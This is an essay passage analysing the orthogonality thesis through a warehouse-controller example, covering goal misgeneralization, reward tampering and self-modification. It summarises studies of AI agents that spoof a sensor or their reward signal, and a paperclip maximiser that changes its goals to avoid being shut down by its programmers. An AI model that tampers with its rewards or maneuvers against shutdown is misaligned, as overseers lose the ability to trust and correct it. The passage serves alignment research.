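Ngo describes two kinds of training that come closer to process orthogonality. In the first, developers train a system on a huge body of text, which provides most of its capabilities, and then specify its goals in a second stage. How much the first stage also shapes the system's goals, and the second its capabilities, is an open empirical question. In the other, developers connect a planner to a separately trained model that scores its plans. The scoring model would have to interpret the planner's internal representation of outcomes, so training the two together would have significant advantages. But the process would then probably stop being orthogonal.

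One commenter agreed that a strong version of the thesis is wrong, because an agent has to learn some goal that leads to good behaviour in training. But he thought capabilities could still progress faster than alignment, so that a system became much more competent without its goals getting closer to what its developers intended. He added that if this were impossible, much of the case for worrying about the goals that systems learn would collapse. Ngo accepted the thesis as "somewhat true", as a deliberately simplified model. In this model, some changes to a training process affect only capabilities and others only alignment, but the model fails on details such as the sequence of tasks an agent needs to become generally intelligent. Partial independence of capabilities and alignment is enough to support the commenter's worry, but it is much weaker than the claim that a learner can give any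 goal to an equally intelligent system.

### Whether training on a goal produces a system that has it

The learner reading promises competence at every goal. It implies the full trained-system claim only if each system also has its goal as a final goal:

∃*L* ∀*g* [C(*L*(*g*), *g*) ∧ F(*L*(*g*), *g*)]

If training on parcels produces a system whose goal is to make the lights above the chutes turn green, the system may sort well in the simulator and still fail this condition. Researchers study this gap in experiments on goal misgeneralization. Such a failure wouldn't refute the trained-system view, but this learner couldn't provide the example that view needs.

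The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that a trained system does not aim at reward. His argument is about algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world to plan with. These algorithms change the network's parameters to make the actions just taken more likely after a high reward and less likely after a low one. Reward therefore controls the size and direction of a change to the network. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way. Training strengthens whatever computations tended to come before reward, and these may have nothing to do with wanting reward.

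The writer Gwern Branwen replied that an algorithm that doesn't aim at reward can still produce a system that does. In his example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left. Another network has memory and is trained by the same method, but receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other, even though its parameters are frozen. Training has produced an inner learner that does follow reward. Branwen adds that the opposite can happen too, because someone could replace the inner learner with a simple rule that counts recent rewards.

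Turner's argument and Branwen's example seem compatible. Turner removes a reason for assuming that a system trained by reward must have reward as its goal, and Branwen shows that the training method doesn't rule this out. But Branwen's example is awkward for the learner view. An inner learner that does whatever earns reward comes closest to being a system that accepts any objective, and for that reason it doesn't seem to have *g* as its final goal. A warehouse controller of this kind would sort parcels only as long as sorting them earned points.

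The same is true of AIXI. Legg and Hutter admit that their agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, because it always maximises reward. When parcels earn the reward, sorting parcels is a subgoal. AIXI would then be a single point on Bostrom's graph, with extreme intelligence and one final goal, rather than a row of points with different goals. A defender could reply that "reward for parcels" and "reward for shelf space" are different goals because different facts satisfy them. But AIXI's goal would be met just as well if it got the parcel reward by tampering with the signal, so its goals are less varied than the reply suggests.

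### Whether a learner can be neutral among goals

So far the argument has assumed that a learner could work equally well on any objective. The usual reason for doubting this is the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen when its performance is averaged over all possible rules with equal weight. For example, suppose there are ten kinds of parcel and two chutes, and the learner has seen where nine of the kinds go. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sorting rules, exactly two fit what it has seen, one sending the tenth kind left and the other sending it right. If all the rules are equally likely, any method of guessing, including tossing a coin, is right half the time.

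The theorem weights every rule equally, including the enormous number in which the cases already seen reveal nothing about the rest. In a real warehouse, similar parcels usually go to similar places. Chollet takes the main lesson to be that a learner has to make assumptions about its data. This rules out a learner that does better than chance in every conceivable world, but a learner can make assumptions about the world that don't favour any goal.

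The assumption behind AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure favours goals with short descriptions, because reward is part of the environment and K(μ) therefore includes the length of the goal's description. Take the controller with the 40-gigabyte catalogue. If the catalogue can't be compressed, this environment has a weight of around 2 to the power of minus 320 billion, so an agent could be hopeless at the catalogue goal and still have practically the same Υ. A high score therefore indicates competence at many goals, mostly simple ones, but not at every goal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Chollet avoids a single absolute scale and measures intelligence over tasks that matter to humans, openly giving up the claim about every goal.

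Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, goes further and proposes that no efficient universal learner exists. His agents explore an environment without outside help, and each goal consists of a starting state and a state to reach. An agent learns a set of goals efficiently if the median amount of exploration it needs, not counting computing steps, stays below a limit set in advance. Raj hypothesises that efficient learning requires the agent to start with certain pieces of information specific to those goals, which he calls microconcepts, and that larger sets of goals require larger agents. An agent without the right microconcepts can get them only by blind, evolutionary change.

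He estimates that such change takes about ½ · 2^R · C/R times as long as efficient learning, where *C* is the number of bits in the smallest agent that can learn the goals efficiently, and *R* is the number of bits within which evolution can always find an improvement. If *C* is 400 million, *R* is 30, and a human takes 25 years to learn the goals, the change would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years of trials, or 170 million years with a billion agents working in parallel.

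The figure depends on principles that Raj hypothesizes but does not prove, and the one about microconcepts nearly assumes the conclusion. His agents also get no help, whereas engineers supply learners with data, simulators and built-in structure. If he is right anyway, the trained-system view would be unaffected, because each goal could have its own agent with the right information. The weak form of the learner view would still hold too, since evolutionary search eventually reaches any goal. But the strong form would be false, because a universal learner would face difficulty far beyond that of many of the goals themselves.

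A learner's feedback also limits which goals it can receive. Arbital's caveat that AIXI-tl can care only about direct functions of its sensory data damages this view more than the trained-system view, because someone who offers AIXI as the universal learner needs it to accept goals about diamonds and can't turn to a different design. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) loosens the restriction by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. The result guarantees a best policy only if the function is continuous. Without continuity, for example, it might be worth pressing a button eventually but always better to press it one step later. The new goals are still about what the agent does and observes, so a convincing fake diamond would satisfy them. Christiano gives some probability to a similar limit in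 practical systems, where only goals about sense data may allow adequate supervision during training.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to the idea that learning can be neutral. It argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden because no agent can examine every sequence of events that might matter, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A chess game with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Organisms cope because their values determine what they notice. Large language models cope because, in learning to predict human text, they absorb human judgements of relevance along with human knowledge. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models, and that a system stripped of these values and told to maximise paperclips would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

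The argument shows convincingly that a learner with limited time has to ignore most things, and that what it should ignore depends on its goal. But the learner can acquire this filter by training on the goal itself. The sorter learned to attend to labels because labels helped it earn points, and when the points were for shelf space instead, the same learner produced a system that attends to gaps. The point about language models is evidence against process orthogonality for one kind of training, in which the same text supplies both knowledge and values. To refute the learner reading, the paper would have to show that for some large class of goals, no learner could acquire useful filters.

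### Knowledge that serves many goals

All these objections are weaker if what an agent learns in pursuing one goal is mostly facts about the world that are useful for other goals too. A controller meant to deliver boxes and one meant to smash them both need to predict whether a box will fall off a belt. Arbital makes this point about science, arguing that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need to value curiosity for its own sake to study electromagnetism, because it can see that the knowledge will be useful for making paperclips later.

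This also explains how a learner can have the assumptions it needs under the no-free-lunch theorem without favouring particular goals. Chollet lists the knowledge that humans seem to be born with: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things are agents with goals, and basic arithmetic and geometry. A learner that started with these assumptions would do badly in a world where objects vanished at random, but in the actual world they would help it whether its goal involved parcels, shelves, gates or paperclips.

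Chollet's framework even has a measure of how much carries over. Let *H*(*s*) be the length of the shortest program that produces a solution *s*, and let *H*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) be the length of the shortest program that produces *s*₂ when it has *s*₁ as input. The difficulty of moving from one task to another is then

*H*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) / *H*(*s*₂)

which is near 0 if the old solution contains almost everything the new one needs, and near 1 if it contains almost nothing. No algorithm can compute it exactly in general, and a short program may still take a long time to find. It does show why a system's failure at a new task can be misleading. A sorter with a detailed internal model of how boxes move might be useless with shelves today and need only a small addition to become good with them.

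The actual sorter probably has no such model, because earning points for parcels never required one. How much learning carries over to a new task depends on how broad the first training was and on whether the learner keeps what it learned. Suppose that learning how boxes and machines behave takes 1,000 hours in the simulator, and that sorting and shelving take another 50 and 80 hours. A learner that starts from scratch each time needs 2,130 hours, and one that keeps its knowledge needs 1,130. For simplicity, Chollet's formalism has the system start each task blank. A learner that keeps its knowledge becomes more neutral among goals as it learns about the world, but nothing in the learner determines which goal it should work on next.

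## The view that the agent is a system able to retrain itself

A self-retraining agent has a final goal that determines what to train for, which a learner on its own lacks. On this view, the warehouse controller with a planner and permission to start training runs is a better model of the agents in Bostrom's thesis than the frozen sorter or the learner that produced it. The controller can't repair a gate today, but it can plan around that obstacle as it would around an empty battery or a locked cupboard.

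People already judge each other this way. Someone who can't drive but takes a job in a village with no bus will probably take driving lessons. Nobody concludes from her first lesson that she is bad at pursuing her career, or that she loves driving for its own sake. Deciding to take lessons is itself means-ends reasoning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

A controller that cares only about parcels can still learn about gates if it plans well, because that knowledge serves its goal. A paperclip maximiser can likewise study electromagnetism without curiosity. As Arbital points out, a critic who expects the controller to neglect gates is claiming to know a better way of reaching its goal than the controller knows. This reply covers missing skills only if the controller can act on what it finds, so it needs to be able to start training.

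### From a jammed gate to a new skill

When gate 4 jams, the controller first has to detect that it lacks a skill, not just that parcels have stopped. Its planner might predict that closing and reopening the gate, the only remedy it has, will work one time in ten. The sorter could not detect a missing skill this way, because it has no estimate of its own chances of success. The controller then decides whether training is worthwhile, based on the resources retraining would take and how often gates are likely to jam.

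Next the controller sets an objective. A good one awards points for parcels that pass through gate 4 and reach their chutes, and deducts points for damage. Awarding a point for every second the gate stands open would be easy to score, but the resulting policy might tear the gate off its hinges. The controller can write the good objective without knowing how to repair a gate, because recognising a working gate is much easier than repairing a broken one. Without that difference, any agent would struggle to direct its own training in a skill it lacked.

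The learner then practises in the simulator. The controller tests the new policy on jams that it kept out of the training, and perhaps on the real gate while the belt is stopped. Finally, it makes the policy available to its planner as the action "run gate repair", along with a prediction of what that action will do.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes much of this sequence for actual learning systems. The agent starts with a subtask and learns an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop. It then learns a model of what the option does and plans with it. The paper leaves out the decision about whether training is worthwhile, and in its introductory example the researchers chose the subtask themselves.

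If a system couldn't repair gates on Monday and can on Tuesday, it may have retrained itself, or its developers may have retrained it. One test is who or what started the training. When the engineers wanted shelf space, they started the run, so the system didn't retrain itself. A sorter that a timer retrains every night on the day's parcels isn't a self-retraining agent either, because nothing in the sorter responds to a missing skill.

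It also matters whose goal sets the objective. The sorter had no use for shelf space, whereas the controller would drop gate repair if parcels stopped going through gate 4. Suppose the controller has to send its request to an engineer, who presses the button. If she approves almost anything, the controller seems to be retraining itself. If she approves only what suits the company, perhaps the company is the agent doing the retraining.

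The last test is whether training uses computing time that the controller could otherwise spend on parcels. If it does, the controller has to weigh training against other ways of getting them sorted. If the company pays for the computing time from a separate budget, the controller has no reason not to train for every conceivable jam, and someone else is deciding which skills are worth having. The three tests can give different results, so some cases will be intermediate.

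### Pursuing something for the sake of something else

This view holds only if subgoals are about as easy to pursue as final goals. If agents that wanted working gates for their own sake were always far better at repairing them, the parcel controller would be at a permanent disadvantage. Yudkowsky discusses a version of this objection in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. According to the objection, agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than agents that want them for making paperclips, so all the competent agents in the real world will want resources for their own sake.

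Yudkowsky replies with a paperclip maximiser whose final goal, *U*₀, is the number of paperclips. It works through a chain of ever smaller subgoals:

- *W*₁: get matter under its control
- *W*₂: explore the universe to find matter
- *W*₃: build interstellar probes
- *W*₁₀: gather the materials for a probe in one place
- *W*₂₀: lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart that carries titanium
- *W*₂₅: move the left controller upward

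Every subgoal includes the condition that achieving it must not interfere with the goals above it. *W*₁ is therefore "get matter under control in a way that allows making paperclips from it". This is narrower than the unconditional *W*₁′, "get matter under control, whether or not it can become paperclips" (*W*₁ ⊂ *W*₁′), and the expected number of paperclips given *W*₁ is high.

An agent that simply wants to hoard resources also needs probes and rails, and its rails must not block its probes. Both it and the agent that wants paperclips therefore have to make many small strategies fit together, and one more target at the end of the chain adds little work. Most of the thinking goes into how to build a probe. Far down the chain, a planner can lay rails without considering what the titanium is for, as long as it considers only ordinary ways of laying them. If its search is broad enough to include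 building an independent superintelligence that just wants to lay train tracks, it has to check what that superintelligence would do to the paperclips.

Yudkowsky compares this with chess programs. The best ones search for the move that makes winning most likely, and don't consist of competing parts, one protecting the queen no matter what while another fights for the centre. He allows that checking every step against a complicated final goal might take 5% more computation, but an agent can do that extra computation. It would gain nothing by building a helper that uses less computation but hoards resources and never gives them back.

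Armstrong argues from the variety of subgoals that final goals can be just as varied. People walk dogs, assemble cars and put sharks into tanks as a means to something else, and they will do almost anything at gunpoint, though the gun doesn't change their intelligence. Armstrong imagines combining the gunman and the threatened person in one AI. One part, which need not be clever, measures progress towards a goal *G* and punishes or erases the other part if there is too little. The other part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything. In a gentler version, the first part acts like a corporation and rewards the second through an internal channel, and the AI's goal can be anything the first part can measure.

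If this works, most goals that an intelligent agent could pursue under threat could also be final goals. But the threatened part still pursues *G* only to survive. Whether the whole AI has *G* as its final goal depends on whether one accepts Armstrong's ice-cream test. He adds that a human-like subagent would quickly make the imposed goal its own, so the AI would no longer need the gun holder. That supports his argument, but it also suggests that the self-retraining agent's subgoals, which are supposed to remain subgoals, might become final goals.

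### Subgoals that require training

Neither argument mentions training. Yudkowsky's planner can check each choice against its paperclip goal when it makes that choice. The parcel controller considers its final goal when it writes the training objective and when it tests the result, but the gate-repair policy then runs without reference to that goal. Armstrong's gun holder supplies a motive but no skill, and threatening the sorter would not teach it to arrange shelves. His construction works because the threatened part is a human-level AI that already has the skills.

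Both arguments can still cover trained subgoals if a training run is another action whose consequences the agent can predict. The subgoal is then "have a policy that repairs gates in a way that lets parcels through", and running the learner is a step towards it. This works only if training preserves the condition about parcels.

Sutton and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale. Their grid has two rooms and 72 cells, not counting the goal. The agent starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the other. Between the start and the doorway is a field where every step carries a penalty of 1. A policy trained to reach the doorway by the shortest path walked straight through the field, while one trained to respect the original reward as well went around it. The researchers then gave a planner an accurate model of each policy. The planner found a good plan much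 faster with the reward-respecting policy than with single steps alone. The shortest-path policy made it slower than single steps alone, possibly because that policy was so rarely part of a good route.

Leaving out discounting, the reward-respecting policy maximised

score = reward on the way + estimated value of the place where the policy stops + bonus for reaching the subgoal

The size of the bonus matters. With a bonus weight of 1 the policy took the detour, but with a weight of 100 it went through the costly field again. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) proposes a simpler compromise, in which the reward at each step is

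*r̃* = *c* · *r* + (1 − *c*) · (−1)

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *c* is between 0 and 1. Suppose a route through a lava pit takes 5 steps, one of which has a reward of −10, and a safe route takes 9 steps with no reward or penalty. With *c* = 0 the totals are −5 and −9, so the policy goes through the lava. With *c* = 0.5 they are −7.5 and −4.5, so it takes the safe route. With *c* = 1 it considers only the ordinary reward and may never reach the subgoal.

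*Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (2018) leaves out the main reward and trains each skill on its subgoal alone, so that the skill can be reused for tasks with other rewards. This seems less important for an agent with one fixed final goal, though such an agent may still need the same skill in places where the penalties along the way differ.

In the two-room experiment, planning eventually found the best route in every case. The policy that ignored the main reward wasted planning time, but the planner had an accurate model of that policy and could choose not to use it. The policy also stopped at a defined point and returned control to the planner. A trained part is more dangerous if the planner's model of it is wrong or if it doesn't stop, as with Yudkowsky's independent track-layer.

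Yudkowsky concludes that an agent trying to maximise *U*₀ will not build a subagent that generally maximises something else. This is convincing if the agent knows what it is building, but an agent that trains a helper knows only what it rewarded. The helper may have learned something else, like the agent in the maze that may have learned to head for red objects instead of doors. A careful controller would therefore limit its gate repairer to a few tools, give it a stopping rule and test it thoroughly. These precautions are probably enough for repairing gates, but they may not be enough for negotiating with customs officials, where a helper needs wide freedom to be useful.

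### What the agent can supervise

Christiano has a more general worry, that training can supervise only goals about sense data. Arbital reports this as one possible reason why only some tractable goals might stay stable in a powerful agent with limited resources, although it isn't his main hypothesis.

Training requires a score for each attempt, and the agent has to calculate the score from something it can observe. If gate 4 has a sensor that reports "open" or "jammed", a policy that holds a magnet to the sensor may score as well as one that repairs the gate. This wouldn't matter to an agent whose final goal was a long row of "open" reports, but the parcel controller's goal is sorted parcels, so it has to run more checks. The problem is worse if the controller retrains its own planner, because it then has to check that the new planner still aims at sorted parcels, and it may only be able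 to score whether the parcels look sorted.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano thought that superintelligences could optimise only things like internal reinforcement, or that no efficient self-improving system could keep a single goal. Christiano answered that the two claims didn't seem meaningfully different given current understanding, and that both roughly described what he was imagining.

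One reply is that in a simulator the controller can score the position of the simulated gate itself, so the magnet wouldn't help. The remaining errors would come from differences between the simulator and the warehouse. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes a related approach to goals in general by defining utility on an agent's model of its environment instead of directly on what it observes. The agent still builds the model from sense data and can still be wrong about the gate, but this is a mistake by the agent's own standard, so it has reason to look for such errors.

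This doesn't show that supervising a goal about the world takes no more resources than supervising a goal about sensors. If it always takes more, that counts against the strong form of the thesis. Christiano's worry would refute the weak form only if no feasible amount of checking were enough for some large class of goals, and nobody has shown that.

The agent must also stay able to learn. The self-retraining reading requires competence at whatever subgoals serve the final goal, so the controller must be able to keep learning after it has learned about gates. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies systems that select changes to their own learning process on limited evidence, such as a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. Suppose the controller has records of 20 jams and keeps making its learner more flexible until the result handles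 all 20. A flexible enough learner can memorise them, so success on those 20 is no evidence that it can handle the next jam. The paper finds that generalization can still be guaranteed for every distribution of data only if the models the agent can reach by changing itself have a fixed limit on their capacity.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that beyond this limit, an agent may no longer generalize from a finite number of corrections. A controller in an actual warehouse could still learn without a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, but if it trained until everything seemed to work, it could damage its ability to learn the next skill.

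### Keeping the same goal through retraining

Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, a tendency he calls goal-content integrity, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it still has later. The controller can forget about gates once the gate works, because they are only a subgoal. Bostrom adds that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and radically change their cognitive architecture. He thinks it might then be better, for some purposes, to individuate them as "teleological threads", by their final values instead of their bodies, memories or abilities.

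By this criterion, a controller that has learned to repair gates is the same agent as before, even if training has changed every parameter. The sorter and the shelf system are different agents, if they are agents at all, although the same learner produced both. The criterion suits the self-retraining view well. It can't fully define identity, since two controllers in different cities might have exactly the same goal, but Bostrom offers it only for some purposes.

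The usual argument that an agent would keep its goal uses Gandhi as an example. In Arbital's version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he predicts that he would then commit murders, which is bad by his present values. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent for a similar reason.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show what this argument assumes. They compare three kinds of agent that can change their own policy or utility function at any step:

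| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts the behaviour of | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either its present or its later policy | seeks a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | is indifferent and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present goal | the policy it will have after the change | makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

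Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens in the game. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and no longer needs to win. The realistic agent predicts that it would play worse chess afterwards, and this counts against the change. It evaluates an outward action *a* together with a new policy π′ by

*Q*(*h*, *a*, π′) = expected value of [*u*(*h*′) + γ · *V*(*h*′, π′)]

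Here *h* is the history so far, *h*′ is the history after the world responds, γ is a discount factor below 1, and *V* is the value of continuing with π′. The agent evaluates all future times with its present utility function *u*, even times when it might have a different one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original goal in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only for a strict gain.

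In this framework, as in Legg and Hutter's, a policy is a rule that selects an action based on the agent's whole history, so ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A controller that trains new skills by a fixed procedure could therefore have a single policy for its whole life. This brings the view closer to the trained-system view, provided that defenders of the trained-system view drop the condition that the parameters stay fixed.

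The theorem is less reassuring about a controller that retrains the network its planner runs on. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption is an important next step. An agent that retrains itself finds out the result only afterwards, so it may lose its goal even if it intends to keep it. Experiments on how goals shift in training are therefore relevant here. Training the gate repairer as a separate network should avoid most of this risk, though the two networks would then share less of what they learn.

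A realistic agent may also protect its goal in a way that limits its learning. Everitt and colleagues note that exploration typically lowers expected utility, so such an agent might change itself to stop exploring. It would keep its goal but could miss skills it needs.

A commenter on Arbital made a related objection, that the Gandhi argument shows that agents will try to preserve their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. Armstrong thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe that all superintelligences converge on a few goals. They have to hold that, for the vast majority of goals, an agent that raises its own intelligence can't preserve its goal, even if it knows the goal might change and tries to prevent that. He accepts that this argument is weaker against the more modest claim that there are some categories of goals a superintelligence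 can't have.

Researchers have also specified agents that stay stable when they reflect on themselves and that accept any utility function. According to Arbital, the computing time of the most recent design in early 2017 was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions it considered. For example, if propositions of size *n* take 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, increasing *n* from 5 to 6 raises the time from about 4 billion steps to about 18 billion billion. Such designs are evidence that stability is possible in principle, but not that an agent with realistic computing power could achieve it.

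### Agents with reason to change their final goals

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal better by giving that goal up. One of Bostrom's exceptions to goal-content integrity applies when a goal takes up a lot of storage. The controller with the 40-gigabyte catalogue, for example, might delete the entries for objects it will almost certainly never see. Another exception involves trust. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its agreements so that others will make deals with it.

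*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that changes its goals to gain trust. A paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to respect their welfare, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects this to lead to more paperclips. Such a change usually makes sense only if the agent expects it to advance its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function that they can at least partly observe.

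A series of such changes can leave an agent working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, although each change was rational by the goal it had at the time. It should have made the first change only if it could also commit to refusing any later change that was worse by its original goal.

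Miller and colleagues accept that an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its goal. They expect an agent facing a few powerful others to change its goal somewhat, and one under extreme competition to give up almost all of it. They therefore claim counterexamples only to the thesis that, in every environment, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence. The self-retraining reading requires only that a suitable agent be possible for each goal, so its defenders can choose an environment in which the goal is stable.

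These cases show that preserving a final goal and achieving it can require different actions. By Bostrom's criterion, the first paperclip maximiser ends its own thread when it adopts the programmers' desires, but this may be the best way to achieve its original goal. The parcel controller has no comparable reason to change its goal when it learns to repair a gate, because nobody would treat it better for valuing gates. If it loses its goal while learning, the cause is more likely to be a training run whose effects it didn't foresee.

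## What counts as pursuing a goal efficiently under each view

A controller that considers training itself to repair gates has to weigh a large cost now against a small saving on every later repair. Let *r* be the running cost, which is what a system spends on one task (in computing time, energy and storage) once it has the skill. Let *T* be the retraining cost, and *n* the number of tasks the system completes before the skill goes out of date. Then

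cost per task = *r* + *T*/*n*

In the warehouse, a planner works out every move afresh and uses 20 units per task (the units are invented). Training a policy to sort parcels takes 1,000 units, and the policy then uses 1 unit per task. Including training, the sorter has used more than the planner after 52 tasks (1,052 units against 1,040) but less from the 53rd task on (1,053 against 1,060 at that point). Training a policy for shelves takes 3,000 units, and it also uses 1 unit per task afterwards, so its total first falls below the planner's at the 158th task (3,158 against 3,160).

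The more tasks the two trained systems do, the less their training adds to the average per task. With training included, the sorter uses an average of 2 units per task over 1,000 tasks, and the shelf system uses 4. Over a million tasks, the averages fall to 1.001 and 1.003. The company can reach a million tasks by copying the sorter to 500 warehouses that each have 2,000 tasks for it. But if suppliers redesign their labels after every 40 tasks, and the sorter has to be trained from scratch each time, *n* is only 40. The planner then uses less than the sorter, 800 units per redesign against 1,040.

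The formula follows a distinction that the researcher Beren Millidge draws in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimization means searching for the best response when a situation arises, as a chess program does by exploring a tree of possible moves. Amortised optimization means learning a function from problems and their solutions, so that a new problem takes only one quick calculation. Obtaining the solutions and learning the function takes a lot of resources, but the amount per use is small if the system uses the function often enough.

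Many systems combine planning with training. AlphaGo, for example, searches ahead in Go, using learned networks to suggest promising moves and estimate how good a position is. In the warehouse, a rough parcel policy might take 200 units of computation to train and reduce planning from 20 units to 6 per task. This hybrid uses less computation in total than pure planning from the 15th task onward, and full training overtakes it only at the 161st. At the 53rd task, where full training overtakes pure planning, the hybrid has used 518 units, about half as much as either.

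### The costs that each view includes

On the trained-system view, the agent is the system that training produces, so its efficiency depends only on the resources it uses when it runs. The sorter and the shelf system are therefore equally efficient, since each uses 1 unit per task.

On the learner view, practice is part of what the agent does, so *T*/*n* counts too, just as early mistakes count in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

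A self-retraining agent has further expenses. It has to work out whether training is worthwhile (*D*), check the new policy before using it (*K*), and bear whatever it loses while it waits for training to finish (*W*). Its cost per task is

*r* + (*T* + *D* + *K* + *W*)/*n*

If *D* is 20, *K* is 100 and *W* is 70, they add 190 to each training run. Over 1,000 tasks, the three views then give these costs:

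| View | Costs that count | Parcels, per task | Shelves, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system | running | 1 | 1 |
| Learner | running and retraining | 2 | 4 |
| Self-retraining agent | running, retraining, deciding, checking and waiting | 2.19 | 4.19 |

The physical events are the same in every row, so two people can agree about everything that happens in the warehouse and still disagree about whether the shelf system is as efficient as the sorter. They might describe this as a disagreement about orthogonality, but they actually disagree about which resource use to attribute to the agent.

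### When an efficient agent declines to retrain

Training a policy to repair gates takes 500 units of resources, and each repair then takes 1. Without training, the planner can clear a jam using 20 units by working through the possible movements of the arms. Training therefore uses fewer resources only if there are at least 27 repairs, at which point training takes 527 units in total and planning takes 540. If the gate jams twice a year and the company will replace it in five years, the controller should expect ten repairs. Planning all ten takes 200 units, while training and then making the repairs takes 510, so the controller is right not to train.

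An agent can pursue its final goal efficiently while remaining inefficient at some of its subgoals. The controller uses twenty times the resources a trained repairer would need to repair a gate, but training for repairs would have left it less computing time for sorting parcels, which is its final goal. On the self-retraining view, efficiency depends on whether the agent makes good decisions about which skills to acquire, and its current skills are poor evidence about that.

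The extra 190 for deciding, checking and waiting moves the break-even point from the 27th repair to the 37th. This overhead seems easy to overlook because it isn't visible in either the trained repairer or the training run. It is modest for repairing gates, but for a skill such as negotiating with customs officials, checking the new policy could easily use more resources than training it.

The controller also doesn't know in advance how often the gate will jam. Leaving the extra 190 aside, one cautious rule is to plan the first 26 repairs and train if a 27th jam occurs. The worst outcome is that the gate never jams again after that. The controller has then spent 1,021 (520 on planning, 500 on training and 1 on the last repair), when it could have spent 527 by training at the start. Under this rule, the controller therefore never spends more than twice what it would have with perfect foresight.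 Any agent that can't see the future will waste some effort this way, whatever its goal, so the waste isn't evidence that some goals are harder to combine with intelligence than others.

### Goals with deadlines

An average over many tasks leaves out when the skill becomes available. If gate 4 jams at 8:30 and the last van leaves at 9:00, a two-hour training run will finish too late to help, even if the gate will jam a thousand more times. The planner might find a repair in twenty minutes, so a sensible controller would plan this repair first and then train for later jams.

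Some deadlines are too short for planning as well. A stack of crates may start to tip and hit the floor two seconds later. A policy with a trained reflex could catch it, so the goal is tractable, but an agent that first had to plan or train would fail. This is a problem for the self-retraining reading as the formula states it, because the agent must be able to become competent at every tractable subgoal that would help. The agent can't meet this requirement if the subgoal is to catch this particular stack, but it can if the subgoal is to catch falling stacks in general and it trains beforehand.

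Training in advance is worthwhile only if the damage it can be expected to prevent exceeds the resources it uses. Suppose learning to catch crates takes 500 worth of resources, and a fall would do 3,000 worth of damage. With a 10% chance of a fall, the expected damage is 300 and training isn't worth it. With a 20% chance it is 600, and training is worth it even for a single use. But a warehouse contains thousands of possible accidents, most of them unlikely, and an agent that trained for all of them would do little else. It will therefore meet some emergencies that a specialist would have handled but it can't, even if it has used its resources as well as it could.

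On the trained-system view, a deadline limits only how long the trained system may take to act. A slow planner may miss a deadline that a quick policy meets, but the length of the training run doesn't matter because training is already over.

### The cost of staying flexible

So far the planner has needed no training at all, which is unrealistic. To predict what an arm will do to a box, it needs a model of the world, and it has to learn that model unless someone builds one for it. Suppose learning the model costs 10,000. A planner that only ever handles one goal would probably never recover this, but the same model can serve many goals. If each goal comes up in 40 tasks and would cost as much to train for as parcels, planning costs 800 per goal and training costs 1,040. The planner saves 240 on each goal and has paid for its model by the 42nd. (If the training runs use the same model as their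 simulator, the 10,000 appears on both sides and drops out of the comparison.)

There are theorems about how much experience a model for every goal requires. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learner explores an environment without any reward, and afterwards has to produce good policies for whatever rewards someone chooses. Its environment has *S* states and *A* actions, and the learner explores it in episodes of *H* steps. The paper's algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows roughly as

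*H*⁵ · *S*² · *A* / ε²

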